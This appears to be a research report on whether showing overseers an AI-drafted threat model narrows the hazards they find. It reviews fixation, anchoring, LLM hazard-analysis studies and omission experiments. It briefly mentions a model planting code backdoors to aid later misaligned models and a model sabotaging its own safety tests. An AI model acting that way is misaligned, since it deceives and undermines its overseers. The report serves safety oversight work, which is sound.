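# Does showing overseers an AI-drafted threat model narrow the hazards they go on to find?

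## What is an AI-drafted threat model, and what would count as narrowing?

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, by what route, and through whom or what. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, chemical plants and cars, and companies that build advanced AI now write them for their own models. Overseers, the people who judge whether an AI system or its safety documents are adequate, have to check the hazards listed (conditions or courses of events that could lead to harm) and look for any that are missing. A large language model can now write the first draft, which saves much tedious work. The worry is that an overseer who reads the draft first becomes less likely to think of what it leaves out.

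Nobody appears to have tested this with overseers of frontier AI. The evidence comes from related experiments on designers who saw an example before they started, people who received incomplete lists of risks, and people who read AI-written reviews or ideas.

### The documents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named six pathways to serious harm in its April 2026 threat model for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model plants backdoors in code to help later models that do not share their developers' aims.

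A risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe each hazard on such a list is. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put risk analysis directly after risk identification in its sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a worked case in which experts estimate the separate factors that make up the risk of a ransomware attack.

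A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published something close to one for Anthropic's deployed models. Its top-level claim is that misaligned autonomous actions pose a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

An evaluation plan lists the tests to run on a system and what each is meant to show. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one that uses creative biology and short computational biology tasks to test whether a model could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research. The plan also includes human baselines and the thresholds that rule the danger in or out.

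If a threat model omits a hazard, nobody estimates its probability, tests for it or addresses it in the safety case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) said of a later Anthropic list of eight pathways that concrete threat models help, but that singling out a few invites people to focus on those and neglect the rest. That objection applies to any list, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Fixation, anchoring and automation bias

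Design fixation occurs when designers stick to the features of a solution they already know or have been given, which limits the other solutions they find. Applied to hazards, it would mean that a reviewer who has just read ten entries about outside attackers thinks of an eleventh attacker but never considers that nobody watches the monitoring alerts during the night shift. This has little to do with trust, because a reviewer who thinks the draft is poor can still end up considering only hazards that fit its categories.

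Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first value or answer, even when people try to adjust away from it. If the draft rates a hazard "low", a sceptical reviewer may raise it to "medium", even though they would have rated it "high" without seeing the draft.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking independently. Missing what the machine fails to flag matters more for omitted hazards, because a reviewer can assume that a hazard left out of the draft doesn't exist. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) lists this kind of over-reliance as a source of correlated failures, in which the person and the machine miss the same thing.

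### How far AI drafting has gone

Safety engineers already use language models for three standard methods of hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a system section by section and uses guidewords such as "more" or "none" to imagine departures from normal operation. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work upward from the parts, identifying how each can fail and what follows. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the losses to avoid, draw the system as controllers that issue commands, and consider how each command could be unsafe because it is missing, given when it should not be, mistimed, or of the wrong duration.

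Automation is appealing in STPA because even a small system can require hundreds of loss scenarios. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) count 20 commands in a system of five components. Four kinds of failure for each command make 80 unsafe control actions, and four kinds of cause for each of those make 320 loss scenarios.

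Practitioners are trying the tools on real equipment. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had a model analyse a portable water production system and gave the output to system experts for review. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared safety documents written by models with those of experienced engineers and concluded that the models can support the engineers' expertise but do not replace it. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, describe earlier work in which language models act as the analyst in building automotive safety cases, and point out that it provides no means of identifying the hazards.

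A search found no public statements from AI laboratories that a model had written the first draft of a threat model, risk analysis, safety case or evaluation plan. The closest practice it found uses Claude as a reviewer rather than a drafter. Anthropic had Claude check the company's August 2026 risk report for omissions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section for a similar review. The same news article reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, so undisclosed help with safety documents would not be surprising, though this is a guess.

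### How good the drafts are

The early benchmark, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), put 78 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT about three versions of a water heater. The answers contained something correct and useful 64% of the time and something incorrect 59% of the time. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. These numbers are now out of date, but one detail of the set-up still matters. The experimenters told ChatGPT which dangerous event to consider and added that there were no others, because in trial runs without that sentence it went on to describe more, such as the water in the tank freezing. The study therefore measured how well a model judges causes that somebody else has proposed, and could not show which hazards the model would have left out.

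Later studies report much higher scores, mostly on the same narrow measure. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators marked 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) "correct and useful". The 98% deserves some suspicion, because the prompt included hazards from unrelated systems as examples and the annotators passed all 22 loss scenarios that were linked to those hazards, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the labels by arguing that STPA allows scenarios that link only to a hazard, but a satellite fault is no use to someone reviewing wheel brakes. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model had missed anything, since the annotators judged only what it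 had written.

*From Documents to Database* (2025) measures omissions in AI-drafted FMEAs for industrial equipment. The test compared the failure locations its system listed for 12 types of equipment with those in expert-written analyses. When the system was given the whole reference document, precision was 99% and recall 84%, so almost everything in the draft was right, but about one in six of the experts' failure locations was missing. A reviewer who spot-checks such a draft will find almost nothing wrong with it. Failure locations are also fairly easy to identify because the reference document describes the equipment's parts, whereas no such document lists the ways an AI agent might cause harm.

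HAZOP drafts have shown nearly the opposite pattern. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote worksheets from the same plant diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so models can evidently imitate an expert's document much more easily than they can match its content.

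The largest recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), draws on 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, all concerning a vehicle that produces drive force the driver did not ask for. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received a traffic scenario and had to write the hazardous event, name the people at risk and rate the danger. They named the people at risk almost perfectly in most runs. For the causal chain behind the event, the best agreement with the experts' version was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that the models generally describe hazardous events well.

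The model's typical fault was leaving out context. In one case the experts described a car on a downhill road that hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead; the model wrote of a "straight urban road" and left out the slope and the distance. So a draft can list a hazard but omit the circumstances that make it dangerous, and a reviewer who only checks the headings will miss the omission.

The models' ratings were even worse. On the car industry's scale of risk classes, the best model had a macro-F1 of 0.261 out of 1, a score that weights rare and common classes equally. Pooled across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that experts had placed in a safety-critical class were rated as needing no special safety measures. That figure rose to 41.0% when the prompt told the models to reason step by step before answering. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025),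 a review of the FMEA literature, also reports that language models speed up authoring but give inconsistent scores. Anchoring on a draft's ratings therefore looks like a real danger, since many of those ratings are wrong.

How much a draft covers depends heavily on which model wrote it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran five models through the same STPA tool on the same three systems (a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller). GPT-4o produced 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. To guard against gaps, the tool uses ordinary code to create a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of failure, which the model must either fill or mark as not applicable, with a reason. But the model also lists the controllers, so if it omits one, the code creates no blanks for that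 controller and the finished table still looks complete.

Some of these scores also come from AI judges, which tend to score generously. In *ARGOS* (2026), AI judges rated AI-written hazard scenarios about 1.5 points higher than three human reviewers did. The reviewers called the well-structured, repetitive output that the judges overrated "Correct Nonsense". Wu and colleagues found that their own AI judge's scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers, but scores can correlate well with experts' and still be consistently too high.

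### Three outcomes to keep apart

In an invented example, a system has 20 hazards and an AI's draft lists 10 of them. A reviewer working without the draft finds 9 hazards, 4 of which are not in the draft. If the same reviewer reads the draft before doing any analysis, they keep its 10 hazards and add 2. Reading the draft first looks good if one counts all the hazards listed, which rise from 9 to 12, but bad if one counts only those missing from the draft, which fall from 4 to 2. In a third arrangement, the reviewer writes a list without seeing the draft and somebody then merges the two, which gives 14 hazards.

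| Order of work | Hazards on the final list | Omitted hazards found, out of 10 | Hazards still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, no draft | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Draft first | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Reviewer's own list merged with the draft | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The draft helped by lengthening the final list from 9 hazards to 12. It also caused narrowing, because the reviewer found only 2 in 10 of the omitted hazards (real hazards that the draft does not mention), down from 4 in 10 without the draft. Narrowing alone does not make the draft a mistake, since a team that would otherwise have had no draft still lists three more hazards with it. The loss is visible only when the list of 12 is compared with the merged list of 14.

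Length is the easiest of these outcomes to measure and the least informative. A reviewer can score well by leaving the draft's entries in place, and bad entries count as much as good ones. At the validity rates that Lee and colleagues measured, a ten-item draft would contain two to four valid scenarios. Omitted hazards are harder to count, because nobody has the full list of hazards outside an invented example. An experimenter can get around this by deleting known items from a list that experts consider complete.

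The number of different hazards a group of reviewers finds can change even when each reviewer's score stays the same. Suppose two reviewers work without the AI's draft and each finds 4 hazards that the draft omits. If they have one hazard in common, they find 7 in total. Now suppose they see the draft first and each finds only 2. Together they find 4 if there is no overlap, but only 2 if they both find the same ones. Scoring each reviewer separately would give the same result in both cases.

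There is some reason to expect drafts from different language models to overlap. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models reviewing cancer research papers mostly named similar limitations to one another, while human experts named different and complementary ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts simulated by a language model varied less in their risk estimates than human experts did. Giving each reviewer a draft from a different model may therefore add less variety than hoped. Neither study looked at people who had read the AI's output, so they don't show whether readers' own findings would also become more alike.

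The case for drafts also depends on overlap. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that even an AI with a poor detection rate can add a lot of safety if it catches the hazards that people tend to miss. In the invented example, the draft adds 5 hazards that the reviewer alone would not have found, and these reach the final list whether the reviewer reads the draft at the start or at the end. But the argument assumes that the reviewer searches as well with the draft as without it. In the example, a reviewer who reads the draft first misses 2 of the reviewer's own 4 hazards.

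## What happens to designers who see an example before they start?

That loss of two hazards is only an assumption, but experiments in engineering design have found something like it. Since 1991, researchers have shown designers a picture of an existing product and then studied what they drew. The designers tend to copy the picture, including its faults, and explore fewer kinds of solution. It is much less clear why they do this and whether it makes their designs worse.

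### The original experiments

Jansson and Smith (1991) asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a cheap, spill-proof coffee cup. All the students had the same written brief, and half also had a drawing of one possible solution with deliberate faults. Students may copy a good feature because they recognise it as a good idea, but they have no such reason to copy a leak, so copied faults are better evidence that the drawing has limited their thinking. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) reused all three tasks for this reason in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, and listed the faults and the signs of copying for each task.

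| Task | Faults in the drawing | Signs of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rack | Bicycles are very hard to mount in the middle | Top mounting, suction cups, tyre rails |
| Measuring cup | Measures only in fixed steps, though the brief asks for any amount; no overflow device | Fixed steps, no overflow device, close overall likeness |
| Coffee cup | Leaks; has a straw and a mouthpiece | Leaks, straws, mouthpieces |

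Smith later summarised the results in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*. In every experiment the two groups produced equal numbers of designs, but students who had seen the drawing were far more likely to use its features, even the faulty ones. The coffee cup was the harshest test, because the instructions identified the straw and mouthpiece as faults and forbade both. Students who had seen the drawing still included them. In a further experiment the researchers also scored creativity, and the group that saw the drawing scored lower.

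The measuring cup is the closest of the three to a threat model that omits a hazard. The drawing lacked an overflow device that the cup needed, and students who saw the drawing tended to leave the device out. Students who worked from the brief alone were less likely to leave it out, even though they had nothing to remind them of it either.

The groups were small. According to notes on the 1991 paper on a Chinese mind-map site, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), the measuring-cup experiment had 15 students who did not see the drawing and 16 who did, all from a final-year mechanical engineering course. The same notes list the professionals as 13 engineers who volunteered from the structural design department of a large company in Fort Worth, Texas. They showed the effect too, but 13 people split two ways makes groups of six or seven, which is weak evidence about professionals in general. Smith's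 summary gives the direction of the effect but no copying rates for any of the experiments, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

In 1993 Smith ran a follow-up with Ward and Schumacher in which people saw three examples instead of one, which is closer to seeing a list of hazards. The participants had to invent toys, or creatures for a planet like Earth. The three example creatures differed from one another, but all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. The three example toys were all electronic, used a ball and involved a lot of physical activity. People who had seen the examples produced as many ideas as people who had not, but far more of their ideas had the shared features, even when the instructions asked for ideas as different from the examples as possible. The hazards in an AI's draft can also share a feature that nobody points out, such as starting with an outside attacker.

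### Discipline, familiarity and expertise

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, reported that attempts to repeat the 1991 result had mostly failed, and that apparent fixation seemed to depend on how familiar people were with existing products. They therefore gave one of the original problems to designers of the same discipline and level of experience as the original participants, and to designers from other disciplines. They also added a second example. Designers from the original discipline showed clear fixation when they saw the original drawing. That drawing did not affect designers from other disciplines, and the second example did not affect anyone.

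Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and other types of fixation*, reviewed a series of such experiments. According to Cross's *Design Cognition*, they compared final-year students in mechanical engineering and industrial design. The engineering students copied the features of a routine example, but when the example was innovative, they used its underlying principle in new designs. The industrial design students produced a wide variety of designs with both kinds of example, and Purcell and Gero described them as "fixated on being different". They suspected that the courses were responsible, since industrial design teachers encourage variety more than engineering teachers do.

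On this account, people fixate on examples whose principles they already know from their own field. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) support it in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, where they found that people copied most when the examples contained common ideas. If the account is right, overseers would be prone to fixation too, because a security specialist who reads an AI's list of well-known attacks is in much the same position as a mechanical engineer who looks at a routine bicycle rack.

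Later results fit this account less well. In *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003) gave the bicycle rack and coffee cup tasks to 89 undergraduates with no specialist training. If fixation needed expertise, these students should hardly have fixated, but they did fixate. Contrary to the 1991 result, instructing them to avoid the faults removed the effect. *Give design a break*, an experiment on rest periods, tested two groups of industrial design students and reports fixation both with a picture of a solution and with a written description of one. The written version is useful here because a threat model is mostly text, whereas the 1991 examples were drawings.

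Perttula and Liikkanen suggest a way to reconcile some of these findings. People with no design training copied the physical details of the pictures, while engineers in the Purcell experiments mostly copied more abstract principles. If so, expertise affects what people copy more than whether they copy. An expert overseer might reject the draft's wording and half its entries but still accept its underlying assumptions about where harm comes from.

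Experience does not reliably protect designers from fixation. *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025) cites six later studies that found fixation among professional and expert designers. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022) also found a statistically detectable effect in engineering designers, and brain areas that process visual and spatial information were more active when they worked with an example.

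Experience can even cause the problem. In a puzzle by the psychologist Luchins, people measure out water with three jars, A, B and C. Filling B, then pouring off A once and C twice, solves all the early problems. With jars of 8, 35 and 3 units and a target of 21, that is 35 − 8 − 6 = 21. A later problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The old formula gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives the answer. Many people who had practised the formula declared such a problem insoluble, while people who had not solved it quickly.

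*Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, by Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, describes work in which Bilalić and colleagues found the same effect in expert chess players. The players had to find the quickest checkmate in a position that allowed a familiar mate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. They missed the three-move mate, but found it when the researchers used a position in which the familiar route did not work. They had the knowledge they needed, but a good answer kept them from using it. An overseer who misses a hazard after reading a decent draft may likewise be capable of finding it without the draft.

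The chess players saw no example, so the block came from their own first idea. Cross describes a similar attachment among experienced mechanical engineers, who typically pursued a single proposal and patched its faults when they might have done better to start again. A reviewer who lists hazards before reading the AI's draft can therefore still get stuck, though on different hazards from those in the draft.

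### Range, novelty and quality

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled the results of 43 design studies in a meta-analysis. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories, which confirms the loss of range seen in the early experiments. A category is a kind of solution. For the problem of children outgrowing their bicycles, two designs for an adjustable frame might count as one category and a hire scheme as another.

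The same people's ideas were also more novel. Solutions with more copied features tended to be better too, though this probably depends on the examples being good. Copying Jansson and Smith's leaking cup would not earn a design good marks. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts an AI's draft will do well only if its entries are sound.

The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common. A single unusual example worked best. Sio and colleagues suggest that it makes people search deeply in one remote part of the problem instead of moving between parts. An AI-drafted threat model usually contains many entries, most of them familiar, and the meta-analysis found the smallest gains under those conditions.

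Design contests offer evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), contests in which designers can see the leading entries produce higher average quality and much lower originality than contests in which they can't. This seems to contradict Sio and colleagues, who found that examples increased novelty. One likely reason for the difference is that contestants all see the same leading entries and move towards them together, so each entry looks less original beside the others. A team of overseers who all read the same draft would be in a similar position.

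The content of the example also matters. In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) distinguished restrictive examples from ones that might stimulate people, which Howard and colleagues call expansive. A restrictive example changes a product in a familiar way, like a shopping trolley with three wheels instead of four. An expansive one adds something original, like a trolley with a display panel that the supermarket doesn't provide. Howard and colleagues report that people who saw an expansive example had more original ideas than people who saw no example, while those who saw a restrictive one had fewer and less creative ideas.

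Howard and colleagues' results also support this, but only weakly. Before the student teams had been taught anything about fixation, they copied most from the drawing of a bicycle rack, which the researchers considered the most restrictive of the three drawings. But only four teams did each task at that stage, and the teams counted the copied features in their own designs.

Examples can also steer people away from particular ideas. In an experiment with two types of stimulus, Vasconcelos found that each encouraged ideas similar to one type and discouraged ideas similar to the other. This is more worrying than copying when people are looking for hazards, because it suggests a draft full of one type of hazard could make the other types harder to think of.

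The evidence on whether seeing an example reduces the number of ideas is mixed. Jansson and Smith found no difference, but several later experiments found that people who saw an example produced fewer. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2017), in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, offer an explanation that may well be right. People who have seen a detailed, labelled sketch make similar sketches themselves, which takes longer than writing a few words. In one of the three studies they reanalysed, 55 first-year engineering students had ten minutes to solve the problem of outgrown bicycles, which is too short for many careful drawings. Of these students, 27 first saw an annotated drawing of a modular bicycle.

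In two of the three studies, people without the example recorded more ideas, and more text-only ideas, while people with it gave more detail. The same could happen with threat models. If every entry in an AI's draft has a paragraph explaining the mechanism and a severity rating, a reviewer may feel obliged to add hazards in the same form and so add fewer of them. An experimenter who counted the additions might then wrongly conclude that the draft had blocked the reviewer's thinking.

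### A mental block, or fewer ideas left to find?

Smith explains fixation through memory. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Australia and keeps thinking of Sydney has more trouble remembering Canberra, because the wrong answer comes to mind first. Each time it does, it becomes easier to recall and the other answers become harder. In memory experiments, people who have learned a list of words and then see some of them at the start of the test recall fewer of the others. If the same happens with a draft, a reviewer who has just read ten hazards would have more trouble recalling an eleventh that they also know.

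Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that a block is needed to explain the loss of range. Examples usually contain common ideas that most people would have thought of anyway. People who have seen the examples can no longer add those ideas as their own, so their range looks smaller even if they search as well as they would have without the examples. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

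If researchers don't count solutions that repeat the examples, a designer's average can fall even without a mental block. Suppose a problem has five common solutions, each of which a designer has an 80% chance of finding, and ten rare ones with a 10% chance each. A designer who sees no examples finds 5 solutions on average (5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1). If the examples contain two of the common solutions and repeats don't count, the average drops by about a third, to 3.4 (3 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1), although the designer's chance of finding each remaining solution hasn't changed. If the examples also caused a mental block that halved those chances, the average would be 1.7.

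In an earlier experiment, Perttula and Liikkanen's team gave half of the participants various examples at the start and gave the other half the same kind of help after twenty minutes. The group that got examples at the start covered significantly fewer categories. The sampling explanation predicts this result, because the other group had already collected the easy ideas during their twenty minutes without help. But a mental block would also explain it, because that group had no examples to block them during that time. Perttula and Liikkanen concede that participants produced some ideas from the examples' categories, and that the experiment could not show why.

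The distinction affects how to measure narrowing. The invented reviewer from the previous section found 9 hazards when working alone, 5 of which were also in the AI's draft. After reading the draft, the reviewer could add only the other 4, even with an unimpaired search. Comparing the 9 hazards with 4 additions would suggest a large loss where there was none. Only the further drop from 4 additions to 2 is narrowing. Many category counts in the design literature don't separate ideas already in the example from ideas it omits, so they probably overstate how much an example damages the search.

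The sampling explanation also has a gap. It accounts for a smaller range, but not for why people who saw a faulty drawing reproduce its faults more often than people who didn't. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that designers break a complicated problem into parts and deliberately borrow a ready-made part for whatever they aren't working on. Someone redesigning a lid, for example, may keep the old straw just to complete the drawing. This is sensible and could explain much of the copying, but it doesn't explain the 1991 coffee cup well, because the instructions had forbidden the straw.

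So both effects are probably at work, but nobody can yet say in what proportions, partly because the studies differ so much. *Inspiration and fixation* reviewed 25 experiments with a similar basic approach and found that the researchers had manipulated 14 different variables. Methods and results both varied greatly. When one team shows students a single flawed drawing, another shows several good ones, and the two measure different things, there is little reason to expect their results to agree.

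The experiments are also short. Perttula and Liikkanen note that participants in the fixation studies they reviewed typically produced three or four ideas, so the results describe only the first stage of a search. In one of their own experiments, people produced fewer ideas as the session went on, but those ideas were more novel. An overseer who spends a week on a safety case may get past a draft's influence when a student with ten minutes could not. The overseer may also stop early because the draft looks complete, whereas the students work to a fixed time limit.

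### Inventing a product and finding hazards

Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, warn that most fixation studies cover a narrow range of work, mainly early ideas for physical products, and ask how far the findings extend to other kinds of design. Hazard analysis differs from that product work even more than other kinds of design do.

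A designer needs only one good coffee cup, so if an example leads the designer deep into one family of cups and a good one comes out, the unexplored families hardly matter. Cross notes that outstanding designers often hold tenaciously to a guiding idea, and doubts that fixation is always bad. An overseer, however, is looking for every serious hazard, and one may lie in a family that nobody explored. The gains in novelty and quality that Sio and colleagues found are therefore less useful to an overseer than to a designer, and the loss of range does more harm. For example, a very original account of how an attacker might steal a model's weights doesn't make up for overlooking that the model could sabotage its own safety tests.

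Overlooking a hazard can also matter more than overlooking a good design. A company that misses a better cup sells a slightly worse one, but an overseer who misses a hazard leaves it without a test or a safeguard. Listing a hazard that turns out to be harmless wastes some hours. The organiser of a design contest might reasonably accept less variety in return for higher average quality. For a first list of hazards, it is usually better to accept lower average quality in return for more variety, because colleagues can strike out weak entries later but can't assess a hazard that nobody wrote down.

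A missed hazard is also easier, in principle, to call a mistake than a missed design idea. When a designer ignores a whole class of coffee cups, researchers can't easily tell whether the designer overlooked it or rejected it. Neroni and colleagues avoided this problem with a computer game in which engineers had to build the cheapest bridge that would carry a train. In some rounds, a bridge had to use every available anchor point to stand up. In others, a cheaper bridge could leave some out. Engineers who had become set on using every anchor point failed to find the cheaper bridges, and researchers could see from each bridge's price what they had missed. Hazard finding falls between these two cases, because a hazard is real whether or not anyone lists it, but outside an experiment there is no complete list to check against.

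Another difference is that copying from an AI's draft is not always an error. Jansson and Smith could count a copied straw as an error because they had designed the task so that using one was wrong. But a reviewer who keeps a valid hazard from the draft is right to do so, and removing it to be original would make the list worse. High agreement with a draft is therefore not in itself a sign of fixation. Copying is an error when the reviewer keeps an invalid entry or a wrong severity rating, which may well happen because some models rate hazards poorly.

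The error that matters most for narrowing is an overseer missing the same hazards the draft misses. Of the nine signs of copying that Howard and colleagues listed, only the missing overflow device is an omission of this kind. The 1991 result for that device gives some support to the idea of narrowing, but it concerns one feature of one product and 31 students. Those students were also designing a cup, with the drawing as an illustration, whereas an overseer's job is to find fault with the draft, which might make its gaps easier to notice.

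## Do people notice what a supplied risk list leaves out, and if not, why?

People have trouble seeing gaps in a list, even when they are judging the list. In a 1978 experiment, people looked at a chart of reasons a car might not start. The experimenters had removed half of the chart, and on average people barely allowed for the missing half. Later experiments with professionals had more mixed results. Auditors who had a client's own paperwork found fewer missing safeguards, but only under some conditions. Code reviewers who saw a colleague's comment found about as many bugs of most kinds as reviewers who didn't, and far more of one kind.

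### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches back to its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complicated system is to fail, and the estimate is too low if a branch is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 test of whether people notice missing branches.

The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh category covered "all other problems". Ninety-three people saw this tree, another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and another 26 saw one without the battery, fuel system and engine. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. Each person then estimated how many of every 100 starting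 failures belonged to each category.

Cars fail for the same reasons whichever tree a person sees, so anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have assigned their share to "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. For people whose tree lacked the first three branches, "all other problems" should therefore have been 46.8%, but it was 14.0%.

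The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the version without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches.

| Group and missing branches | "All other" with the full tree | "All other" with the pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
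| Lay people: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Lay people: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while lay people with the same tree moved 16%. The groups of 13 and 16 are too small to support a firm conclusion about that difference. But even the mechanics gave "all other problems" less than half of what it should have had.

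The first group of lay people noticed little of what was missing. Removing the three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling up the rest to total 100% raises "all other problems" from 7.8% to 12.8%, without any thought about what is missing. People shown the shortened tree gave 14.0%. They also kept the battery, fuel system and engine in almost the same proportions as in the full tree, about 50 to 36 to 14. On average, they answered much as they would have if starting systems and ignitions never failed. The same calculation for the mechanics gives 9.7%, well below their actual answer of 21.5%, so they did make some allowance for the missing branches.

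In a second study, which confirmed the first, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A threat model with half its hazards missing could likewise make an AI system look safer than a complete one would.

In 1988 Dubé-Rioux and Russo repeated the experiment with managers, who also gave too little to the catch-all category. Having people extend the tree themselves reduced the error, but that remedy may not always work. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who produced more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who produced fewer. Thinking of many reasons was hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. This mainly affected people who knew little about the subject, while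 people who knew more relied on the reasons they had come up with. An overseer in an unfamiliar field who struggles to add an eleventh hazard to a draft of ten may therefore wrongly conclude that the draft is nearly complete.

The 1978 experiment doesn't by itself show that the pruned tree narrowed what people thought of. Participants didn't have to name missing causes, and someone who gave 14% to "all other problems" might have mentioned the starter motor at once if asked. Every group also saw some kind of tree, and people with no tree might have overlooked the starting system too. In that case, the pruned tree left people no worse off than having no tree.

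The missing branches were also unusually easy to notice, because most drivers have heard of a car's ignition. Slovic and colleagues list real cases in which experts overlooked much less obvious hazards. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables of several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees prevent small floods and so encourage people to build on the flood plain, where the floods that still come do more damage. All three hazards come from interactions, either between parts or between people and a safeguard. A tree drawn part by part has no obvious place for such interactions, and people who don't notice that the ignition system is missing are unlikely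 to notice that these are missing too.

### Auditors, project managers and code reviewers

Auditors routinely have to spot omissions. A company's internal controls are checks built into its procedures, such as a rule that the employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. If a control is missing, errors or fraud can get through, so the auditor has to notice its absence, often while reading the client's description of the controls it does have.

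Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009), in *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, asked 395 experienced auditors to find missing controls. Some received a control matrix that the client had already filled in, and others received a blank one. Some auditors in each group also received a flowchart of the business process. The auditors with a blank matrix and a flowchart found significantly more missing controls than any of the other three groups, which did not differ from one another.

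The flowchart helped only when auditors had to fill in the matrix themselves. Auditors who had both the flowchart and the client's version of the matrix found no more omissions than auditors who had no flowchart. This is good evidence of narrowing because the participants were professionals, the study counted the omissions they found, and the comparison group worked without the client's version. Auditors are supposed to be sceptical of what a client tells them, but any scepticism these auditors had did not prevent the loss.

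When auditors had no flowchart, the client's matrix did no measurable harm, possibly because they had too little information about the process to find many missing controls with either matrix.

Bierstaker and colleagues advise an "own list first" order, in which auditors get a flowchart and complete their own evaluation before they read the client's documents. The advice is sensible, but they did not test this order in their experiment, since no group filled in its own matrix before reading the client's.

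Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested generic lists instead of a client's documents. They gave 69 auditors a fraud case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken enforcement action, so rating the fraud risk low was a mistake. Auditors who used a standard checklist, arranged by the risk categories of a US auditing standard, rated the risk lower than auditors without one.

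The same experiment compared auditors who received a standard audit program, a ready-made list of tests, with auditors who received none. Asare and Wright scored each auditor's plan against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. The auditors with the standard program designed less effective plans for detecting the fraud. They were also no more willing to consult fraud specialists, so they did not make up for their weaker plans by seeking help. An AI-drafted evaluation plan is similar to a standard audit program, and an overseer who starts from one could choose tests that suit an ordinary system but miss what is unusual about the system being evaluated.

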